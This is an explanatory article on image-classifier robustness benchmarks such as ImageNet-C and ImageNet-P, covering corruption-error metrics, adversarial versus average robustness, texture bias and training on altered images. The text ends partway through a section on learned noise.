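# What corruption, rendition and natural adversarial image benchmarks revealed about scale, pretraining and data augmentation

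## Image classifiers, ImageNet and the meaning of robustness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Its robustness is, roughly, how well it still works when the pictures change, for example when fog hides part of the object, when the object appears somewhere unusual, or when it is drawn instead of photographed. From 2018 on, researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere published test sets that measure this. The best known are ImageNet-C (photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions), ImageNet-A (ordinary photographs that one particular model misclassified) and ImageNet-R (paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions). All of them take their classes from an older dataset, ImageNet, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing what ImageNet contains and how its makers collected it.

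### Classifiers and their errors

These classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A network takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values, computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The parameters start out random. A training procedure then runs labelled pictures through the network, compares the scores with the correct labels and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) ran up to 600,000 such steps with 256 pictures in each, or about 120 passes through ImageNet's training photographs.

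The usual measure of success is top-1 error, the share of test pictures on which the highest-scoring class differs from the label. Accuracy is the remaining share, so a top-1 error of 23.9% is an accuracy of 76.1%. The yearly ImageNet competition used top-5 error, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that each picture carries only one label, so a picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a program cannot determine which of the two is the label. Robustness researchers mostly report top-1 error, which is much higher than top-5 error. The winning entry of 2015 had a top-5 error of 3.57%, while a good single network of the same design has a top-1 error of nearly a quarter.

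### What ImageNet contains

In August 2014 the full ImageNet database held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories taken from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The organisers picked 1,000 of these categories for the competition, and the list has not changed since 2012. This smaller set has 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so most researchers test on the validation pictures instead. "Trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on the 1,000-class set, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The full database is called ImageNet-21K. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds and only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

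The pictures came from Flickr and several search engines. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers searched for each category under all its synonyms, lengthened the queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked the results. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that each worker saw a description of one class above a grid of candidate pictures and selected those that contained the object, with instructions to ignore clutter and anything that partly hid it. Only pictures with a convincing majority of votes entered the dataset. The labels are good by this standard, as the organisers found five errors when they checked 1,500 test pictures by hand.

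Workers in this scheme only confirmed or rejected a label that the search query had already set, so they never had to name an object. The collection excluded pictures that left most workers unsure, which probably tilts it towards recognisable examples, regardless of the instructions about clutter.

ImageNet also had a rule about the medium, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) quotes as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A handful of classes contain many renditions anyway, including "triceratops", since no live one can be photographed. But on the whole, ImageNet contains very few drawn dogs or carved lighthouses for a network to learn from.

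The validation and test images came from a single collection effort that used the same method as for the training images, and the organisers split them at random. Good accuracy on them therefore shows that a classifier can handle new images of the same kind, but it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other kinds.

### Four families of models

AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and turned the field towards large neural networks. It is a convolutional network with about 60 million parameters. Its first layer slides small learned filters across the image, and later convolutional layers slide more filters across the results.

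Past a certain depth, adding layers to an image classifier made it less accurate. Kaiming He and colleagues, then at Microsoft Research, found that a plain network with 34 layers had a higher error (28.54%) than one with 18 (27.94%). In December 2015 they introduced the residual network, or ResNet, to fix this. It has shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so the block only has to learn a correction. With shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%, and networks of up to 152 layers became trainable. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, has about 25 million parameters and became the standard model for robustness experiments.

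*Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Girshick and colleagues, November 2016) introduced ResNeXt, which splits each block into 32 narrow parallel paths and adds up their outputs. This lowered the error without adding parameters.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, October 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which uses almost no convolution. The model cuts each image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and feeds the resulting sequence to a transformer, the architecture that language models use. Information can pass between any two patches from the first layer on. The three versions have 86, 307 and 632 million parameters.

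| Model | Year | Parameters | Top-1 error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 43.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 25.5 million | 23.9% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 2016 | 25.0 million | 22.2% |
| Vision transformer, largest version | 2020 | 632 million | 11.45%, after pretraining on 303 million other pictures |

AlexNet has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50 and nearly twice the error, so a newer, more accurate model need not be larger. Robustness researchers generally use "larger models" to mean deeper or wider members of one family.

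### Pretraining, fine-tuning and augmentation

The result in the last row of the table also depends on pretraining, which means training a network first on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning is the shorter round of training on the task at hand that follows. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their largest model on JFT-300M, a Google-internal collection of 303 million pictures in 18,000 classes. To make it recognise breeds of cat and dog, they replaced the final layer, which produced one score for each of the 18,000 classes, with a new layer that had one output per breed, and continued training on pet photographs. The model then reached 97.56% accuracy on a standard pet dataset. They obtained the ImageNet figure in the table the same way, by fine-tuning the pretrained model on ImageNet.

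Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training pictures. He and colleagues resized each photograph at random, cut out a 224-by-224-pixel square at a random position, and sometimes mirrored it. They kept the label, since a mirrored goldfish is still a goldfish. A 256-by-256-pixel photograph contains 1,089 such squares, or 2,178 with their mirror images, so the network seldom receives the same input twice. Nearly every ImageNet model is trained with crops and mirror images, which are mild changes. The augmentations that researchers later proposed to improve robustness distort pictures far more.

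### Distribution shift

Training and test images share a distribution when they come from the same process. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and its test data. Test data that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and other test data are called out-of-distribution.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish two main types of distribution shift. A synthetic shift comes from modifying existing pictures to test robustness, for instance by adding grain, blur or simulated snow. A natural shift involves only unmodified pictures, such as new photographs of the same classes or successive frames of a video. Paintings count as natural because nobody altered them for the test.

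Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and control. A researcher can apply the same blur to 50,000 photographs, increase it in steps, and know that nothing else has changed. Natural shifts are closer to the changes a classifier has to handle in use, but they are much harder to describe. Hendrycks and colleagues collected pictures of shop fronts in France to test models trained on shop fronts in North America, and the two sets differ in architecture, signs and design all at once. The main dispute in this field became whether success on synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones.

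A fall in accuracy indicates a weakness in a classifier only if the task is still possible. If blur has wiped out the object, or the label is wrong, an error is not evidence of such a weakness. Taori and colleagues therefore concentrated on natural shifts whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would lose little or no accuracy.

### Average damage and worst-case attack

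In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021) defines robustness as "the preservation of functionality under changing conditions". This definition is broad enough to cover two quantities that behave differently.

Corruption robustness is an average. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a picture with label $y$ from the ordinary distribution $D$, and $C$ a collection of corruptions such as fog or motion blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as

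$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big].$$

To measure corruption robustness, researchers apply each corruption to the test images, record the classifier's accuracy, and average over the corruptions. They choose the corruptions without regard to the classifier being tested.

Adversarial robustness is a minimum. Here an attacker who knows the classifier looks for the most harmful change $\delta$ to each picture, within a small budget $b$:

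$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le b}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right under every permitted change, and 0 otherwise. (Hendrycks and Dietterich write the minimum outside the probability, which taken literally means one change for all pictures. In practice the attacker chooses a change for each picture, as in the formula here.) The symbol $\|\delta\|_p$ stands for the size of the change. A common limit on ImageNet is 4/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that people hardly notice.

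A small invented example shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose that every test picture has ten altered versions, and that a classifier gets nine of them right and one wrong:

- average over the ten versions: 9/10, or 90%
- minimum over the ten versions: 0, or 0%

Real networks come close to this. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a public ranking of robust models, reports tests of a standard network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 94.78% on clean pictures, 73.46% on corrupted ones and 0.0% under attack. The paper gives the following accuracies for ImageNet.

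| ImageNet model | Clean | Common corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.52% | 38.12% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, adversarial training | 68.46% | 34.60% | 38.14% |

The second model was produced by adversarial training, which means training on pictures that an attack has already altered. This raised accuracy under attack from zero to 38.14%. The second network is also wider, but width does not explain the gain, because an ordinary ResNet-50 trained the same way reached 34.96%. Adversarial training helped very little against common corruptions. Both models keep about half of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, and the adversarially trained one starts from a lower level. Its average accuracy on corrupted images is even slightly lower than its accuracy under attack, because heavy fog changes a picture far more than an attack that shifts each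 pixel value by at most 4 steps in 255.

The average over fixed corruptions is also more reliable than the minimum, because anyone can compute it exactly. Finding the minimum requires a search for harmful changes, and the search can miss some, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true minimum. Croce and colleagues run four attacks in sequence for this reason.

Whether worst-case or average-case robustness matters more depends on the application. Someone trying to get malware past a detector has good reason to look for the worst case. Yet Basart considers the usual assumption, an attacker with full access to the model and its input, largely unrealistic as a security threat. Speech recognition researchers had long focused on the average case because, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out, street noise and background chatter are always present, unlike attackers.

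### Why researchers built the tests

Several researchers worked on more than one of the benchmarks. Dan Hendrycks of UC Berkeley built ImageNet-C with Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University. Larger groups that included Steven Basart of the University of Chicago and Berkeley professors Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song built ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

Several of the researchers behind these benchmarks had safety in mind from the start. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) list robustness as one of four research problems, alongside monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values) and the safe handling of AI systems in a wider setting. They base their argument on rare events. A stop sign is among the simplest objects on a road, but it may be tilted, half hidden or made of lights, and sometimes a driver should ignore it, as when it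 is printed on a shirt or a traffic officer holds it upside down. Such cases are individually unusual but numerous, and one mistake can kill. They write that driving systems still failed on these cases after training on internet data and petabytes of driving data. Outside vision, they cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

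A picture test is only a limited analogy for such situations. A classifier that labels the officer's upside-down sign "stop sign" is correct, but a car that stops for it has made an error. The benchmarks can measure the narrower ability to recognise a familiar object in an unfamiliar picture, which is necessary for a safe system but not sufficient.

By 2020 the literature offered several remedies for poor robustness, and Hendrycks and colleagues set them out as hypotheses to test. Larger models might be more robust. So might models pretrained on more, and more varied, pictures, or models trained on heavily altered images. (A fourth hypothesis concerned self-attention, the mechanism inside transformers, as an addition to convolutional networks.)

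All of these remedies can also raise accuracy on ordinary images, which makes it hard to tell how much they improve robustness. Suppose a larger network gains ten points on clean photographs and ten on blurred ones. It has become more accurate, but whether it has become more robust depends on how much any other network with the same clean accuracy would have gained on the blurred photographs. Taori and colleagues insist on distinguishing robustness from accuracy in this way.

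The effects of the remedies also depend on one another. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet alone, the 307-million-parameter version did worse than the one with 86 million. Pretraining on the 14 million pictures of ImageNet-21K made the two about equal, and the full benefit of size appeared only with 303 million pictures. An experiment that changes size and data together cannot separate their effects.

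## ImageNet-C and the first measurements of corruption robustness, 2018 to 2019

By 2018 several groups had shown that ordinary damage to a picture confuses image classifiers. One had made Google's commercial image recognition service fail by adding impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with random colours. But each group tested its own selection of corruptions, so results were hard to compare and researchers could pick favourable corruptions. In July 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a fixed set, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. The final version of their paper, from 2019, kept ImageNet-C and added ImageNet-P, which tests how steady a classifier's predictions are when a picture changes slightly.

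### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C consists of algorithmically corrupted copies of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, give 75 copies of every photograph, or 3.75 million images in all.

| Group | Test corruptions | Extra corruption for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
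| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the corruptions imitate damage that occurs in real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, and frost when ice crystals cover the lens. Where possible, the program varies the corruption between pictures, for example by giving each photograph a different fog cloud. The severity ranges from hardly noticeable to nearly destroying the picture.

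ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on. People do this easily, for instance when they see a new Instagram filter. The 2018 version of the paper therefore ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, Hendrycks and Dietterich only discourage it, and ask researchers who do it to say so. They allow extra training data, standard cropping and mirroring, and other distortions such as uniform noise. The four extra corruptions are for tuning methods, since researchers who tune on the test corruptions will overestimate robustness.

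The rule is hard to enforce because some corruptions outside the test closely resemble those in it. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained a ResNet-18 to sort ImageNet pictures into five broad animal classes. Under Gaussian noise, it kept 81% of its clean accuracy. An identical network also trained on speckle noise kept 97%. So a researcher can train on speckle noise, which is not one of the 15 test corruptions, and still get most of the benefit of training on one of them.

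ImageNet-C's file format affects the scores that networks get on it. The published pictures are lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also carries some compression damage. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared these files with the same corruptions applied in memory. A network trained on Gaussian noise got 57% of pictures right under the most severe Gaussian noise applied in memory, but only 10% on the published files, although people can hardly see the difference. Averaged over the five severities, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the files. Most of the apparent robustness was therefore limited to noise in the exact form that the network had trained on. The project's documentation strongly recommends the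 published files, so that everyone tests on identical pictures. Taori and colleagues later treated the stored and in-memory versions as separate tests.

### Corruption Error and its relative version

Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The Corruption Error adds up the errors over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

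The mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 Corruption Errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for how hard each corruption is. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise, and without some adjustment the hard corruptions would dominate the average.

A low mCE can simply mean that the classifier is good at recognising things. To measure how much a classifier gets worse, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract its error on clean pictures first:

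$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

A hypothetical example with a single corruption shows how the two can disagree. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images and 80% of corrupted ones, while a newer model misclassifies 23.9% and 62%.

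- Corruption Error: 62 / 80 = 77.5%
- Relative Corruption Error: (62 − 23.9) / (80 − 43.5) = 38.1 / 36.5, or about 104%

The newer model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more from clean images to corrupted ones.

### From AlexNet to ResNet-50, and beyond

The measurements came out very close to this example. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet pictures. (VGG networks are plain convolutional networks from 2014. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.)

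| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

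The mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, so the newer network handled corrupted images better. But its relative mCE was 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. The published figures for each corruption imply that AlexNet misclassified about 79% of corrupted images and ResNet-50 about 61%. Corruption therefore lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 37. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that higher accuracy on clean images explained most of the improvement in mCE, and that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

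In the lower half of the table, by contrast, the larger networks improved more on corrupted pictures than their clean accuracy would lead one to expect. ResNeXt-101 has only 1.9 points less clean error than ResNeXt-50, but its mCE is 6.0 points lower and its relative mCE is 80.1, down from 88.6. The larger DenseNet has 2.7 points less clean error than the smaller one and 7.0 points less mCE. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, by comparison, clean error fell 19.6 points and mCE only 23.3. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that still deeper and wider models might improve further.

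The two findings are compatible because they concern different networks. The comparison of AlexNet with ResNet-50 covers designs from 2012 to 2015, and extra size didn't reduce degradation among these either. The relative mCE barely changed from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 (103.9 to 105.0) or from VGG-11 to VGG-19. Degradation is lower in the DenseNets and ResNeXts, which combine the outputs of many layers or parallel paths, even without extra size. DenseNet-121 has a lower mCE than ResNet-50 despite a higher clean error, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. Within these two families, the larger networks are more robust still. The 2019 results therefore link size to robustness only in these two families, based on one pair of networks in each.

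Hendrycks and Dietterich found no evidence that simplifying networks makes them more robust to corruption. They tested CondenseNets, very small networks that save computation by removing many connections. One with 26.3% clean error had an mCE of 80.8%, well above DenseNet-121's at similar accuracy, and heavier pruning raised the mCE to 84.6%.

The effect of size looks weaker in later measurements. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested many pretrained networks with the same procedure. DenseNet-161 beat DenseNet-121 by only three points of mCE (69.1 against 72.1), less than half the 2019 gap. ResNet-50 scored 68.0, with a relative mCE of 98.3, and narrowly beat ResNeXt-50 at 69.8. This ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 80.1%, four points above the 2019 one, and an mCE almost nine points lower, presumably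 because of a better training recipe. If so, training may also explain some of the 2019 differences between architectures.

Among the networks that had trained on ImageNet alone, Wang and colleagues found that mCE fell roughly in line with the number of parameters up to about 100 million, and very little after that. A transformer called MaxViT, for example, went from 46.5 to 46.0 when its parameters rose from 119 to 212 million. Their sample mixes many designs and recipes, so the 100-million mark is a description of those models and not a law. (The best model in the survey, which had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, reached 28.6, far below anything available when ImageNet-C came out.)

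In both studies the networks came ready-trained from their developers, so neither could vary size while holding the training recipe fixed.

### Cheaper remedies

Hendrycks and Dietterich also looked for improvements that don't require a larger network. Multigrid networks and multi-scale dense networks process a picture at several resolutions at once in every layer, whereas an ordinary convolutional network gradually builds up a view of the whole. Both had slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 (24.6% against 23.9%) but lower mCE, at 73.3% and 73.6%. The Multigrid network did especially well on noise, plausibly because a coarse view of the picture averages out errors in single pixels.

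Another method processes each image with Contrast Limited Adaptive Histogram Equalization before the network receives it. This evens out the contrast within each region of the image and limits how strongly faint differences are amplified. After five more epochs of training on images processed this way, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7% to 74.5%, with small gains on nearly all corruptions. Training on Stylized ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet images repainted in the style of artworks, reduced mCE more, to 69.3%.

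When Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from the pictures with a standard program that first estimates how much noise a picture contains, the mCE worsened to 82.1%. The program probably also wiped out fine detail in pictures that had no noise, and so lost more on the other corruptions than it gained on noise. Averaging a network's predictions over ten crops of each picture raised accuracy, but corruption robustness rose no faster than accuracy. Stability training, which penalises a network for giving different scores to a clean picture and a noisy copy, made the mCE worse at every setting they tried.

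### ImageNet-P and steady predictions

ImageNet-P measures whether a classifier keeps the same prediction, right or wrong, while a picture changes slightly. Each validation photograph starts a sequence of more than 30 frames. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The ten types of change are two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling.

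For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the top prediction changes:

$$\mathrm{FP}^{f}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x^{(i)}_{j})\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big).$$

Here $x^{(i)}_{j}$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$. In noise sequences, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead, because noise does not build up from frame to frame. The mean flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten types.

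On scaling sequences, a ResNet-18's predicted class changes between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time. That averages more than four changes over 30 steps, even though the object has only grown or shrunk a little and no attacker is involved. AlexNet's rate is higher, at 23.5%.

Steadiness and corruption robustness are different properties. VGG-19 has a higher mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%) but a lower mean flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%). Multiscale networks improved corruption robustness but did not noticeably improve steadiness. Larger networks improved both. The mean flip rate fell from 56.4% to 46.9% from the smaller to the larger DenseNet, and from 52.4% to 43.2% for the two ResNeXts.

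The strangest result involved a defence against attacks that had already failed. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar class scores to a picture and to an attacked copy of it. They reported that this raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, then attacked the published models with the same budget but let the search run for up to 1,000 steps, where the original evaluation code used 20 by default. Accuracy fell to 0.6%. (Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from other models, which they had not released.)

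Hendrycks and Dietterich tested the defence anyway, on a version of ImageNet-P made from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. After fine-tuning with logit pairing, a ResNet-50's predictions changed 41% less often, and the gain extended to noise, blur, weather and digital changes.

Some geometry from Ford and colleagues helps to explain how a network can be steady under random changes and still fall to an attack. Treat a picture as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and suppose that a flat boundary separates the right answers from the wrong ones. If the classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of noisy copies, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each dimension, then the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

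$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of only 1%, this distance is about 0.23. The noise itself moves a small CIFAR-10 picture, with its 3,072 pixel values, by about 5.5. So a classifier can get 99% of noisy copies right while an error lies more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy copy. Random noise almost never points straight at the boundary, whereas an attacker looks for exactly that direction. Ford and colleagues found that real networks roughly follow this formula.

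Other broken defences do not necessarily bring the same benefit. Ford and colleagues tested several, most of which clean up or alter the picture before classification, and found no improvement under Gaussian noise. Logit pairing differs because it directly rewards similar scores for similar pictures, which is close to what the flip probability measures. The flip probability also ignores the correct label, so a classifier that gave every picture the same label would have a perfect score of zero.

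### What the mCE hides

Because the mCE divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, a point of error counts for more on corruptions that AlexNet handled well. A point on brightness weighs 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise. In the relative mCE the factor is almost four, because AlexNet lost only 13 points of accuracy to brightness changes but 49 to impulse noise. ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105 averages very unequal values, from 62 for brightness and 79 for fog to 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic distortion.

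Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong, which makes the mCE a plain average of error rates. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses this average and adds a second one that leaves out the noise corruptions. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average alongside the mCE. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021), a study of transformers and other newer designs, drops the AlexNet baseline because those designs differ so much from convolutional networks, and uses only two of the five severities. Figures labeled "mCE" are therefore not always comparable. Even under the standard formula, an ordinary ResNet-50 has two baseline mCEs in the project's documentation, 76.7% and 80.6%, a gap larger than the gain from histogram equalization.

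Three of the 15 corruptions are noise and four are blur, while rotation, translation and objects that block the view are missing. Laugros and colleagues found that a network trained on one kind of noise also resists the others, and that the same holds for blur. This may depend on the set-up, because earlier work cited by Hendrycks and Dietterich found that training on one blur is not enough for other blurs. Where it holds, a method that handles one noise and one blur does better on seven corruptions, which make up nearly half of the average because all 15 are weighted equally.

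The mix of corruptions in a benchmark can decide whether a method appears to improve robustness. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improves the average over common corruptions, and Laugros and colleagues found that it does not, but their results on individual corruptions were similar. In both studies, adversarial training helped against noise and blur and hurt on contrast. In Ford and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. Laugros and colleagues deliberately included only one noise and one blur among their ten corruptions, and an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both kept 85% of their clean accuracy on average. If the noise result counted three times and the blur result four times, as in ImageNet-C, the averages would be 83% for the ordinary network and 88% for the adversarially trained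 one.

Relative mCE's dependence on clean error affects the main finding, that robustness barely changed between 2012 and 2015. Relative mCE counts lost points of accuracy, and an accurate network has more points to lose. A program that guessed at random would lose none and get a perfect score of zero. Laugros and colleagues instead divide accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. By that measure, ResNet-50, which keeps about 51% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, is clearly more robust than AlexNet, which keeps about 37%. The finding therefore holds for points lost but not for the share of accuracy kept. Neither measure compares a network's corrupted accuracy with what would be expected from its clean accuracy, as Taori and colleagues' effective robustness later did.

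## Training on altered images, 2018 to 2021

From late 2018 to 2020, researchers lowered the mCE of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 53.6% by altering its training images in ways that ImageNet-C's rules allow. The architecture and the underlying photographs stayed the same, and the error on clean images barely changed, from 23.9% to 24.2%. Unlike the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50, this gain cannot come from better accuracy on clean images, and researchers still disagree about what explains it.

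### Texture bias and Stylized ImageNet

According to one early explanation, networks handle corruption badly because they recognise objects by surface texture, which noise and snow destroy more easily than outlines. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures whose shape and texture disagree. They made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, for example giving a cat the skin of an elephant. They used only objects and textures that all four networks in the study recognised when shown separately. Ten people and the four networks then sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories.

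When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet. Relying on texture works well on ImageNet. A variant of ResNet-50 that only combines evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, reaches 70.0% top-5 accuracy there.

Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. Their method passes the photograph through a network, adjusts its features to match the mean and variance of the painting's features, and turns the result back into a picture. A lemur keeps its outline, but its fur may turn into brush strokes, so texture no longer predicts the class. A patch-based network reached only 10.0% accuracy on the dataset. A ResNet-50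 trained on it classified by shape in 81% of conflicts between shape and texture.

Reliance on shape does not fully explain performance on ImageNet-C. The network trained only on stylized pictures relied on shape the most, but its mCE was 77.3%, slightly worse than the 76.7% of ordinary training. A network trained on stylized and ordinary pictures together achieved the well-known figure of 69.3%. Further training on ordinary pictures raised that network's clean accuracy above the original ResNet-50's, but its mCE worsened to 73.8%.

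The mCE somewhat understates the robustness of the network trained only on stylized pictures, because that network classified just 60.2% of clean photographs correctly. The published figures imply that it and the ordinary network both classified about 39% of corrupted pictures correctly, so corruption lowered its accuracy by about 21 points and the ordinary network's by 37. The stylized-only network did better than the ordinary one on noise and contrast but clearly worse on defocus blur, perhaps because paintings are full of sharp edges and fine detail.

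Comparisons between architectures also fit the texture account poorly. AlexNet chooses the shape about twice as often as ResNet-50 yet does worse on all 15 corruptions, though it is also the weaker classifier overall. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2024 evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper in which several assumptions linking such biases to robustness did not hold. Training on both stylized and ordinary pictures clearly helps, but the evidence that it helps by making networks use shape is weaker.

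### Gaussian noise and learned noise

Adding random noise to the training pictures is much simpler than repainting them, but early results were disappointing. Ford and colleagues had raised a network's average accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 38.8% to 42.7% this way. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better results by changing the training details. They started from a trained ResNet-50, left half of every batch clean, and used a single heavy noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The mCE fell from 77% to 64%, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original.

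Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so this result breaks the benchmark's rule, and Rusak and colleagues mark it accordingly. But accuracy also rose on the 12 non-noise corruptions, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Training on speckle noise, which the rules allow, gave an mCE of 68%, slightly better than training on Stylized ImageNet.

They then replaced the fixed noise with noise that a second small network, the generator, learns to produce. The generator turns random numbers into a noise pattern $\delta$ of fixed total size. Its parameters $\phi$ change so as to raise the classifier's loss $L$, while the classifier's parameters $\theta$ change so as to lower it:

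$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_{\phi}}\big[L(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

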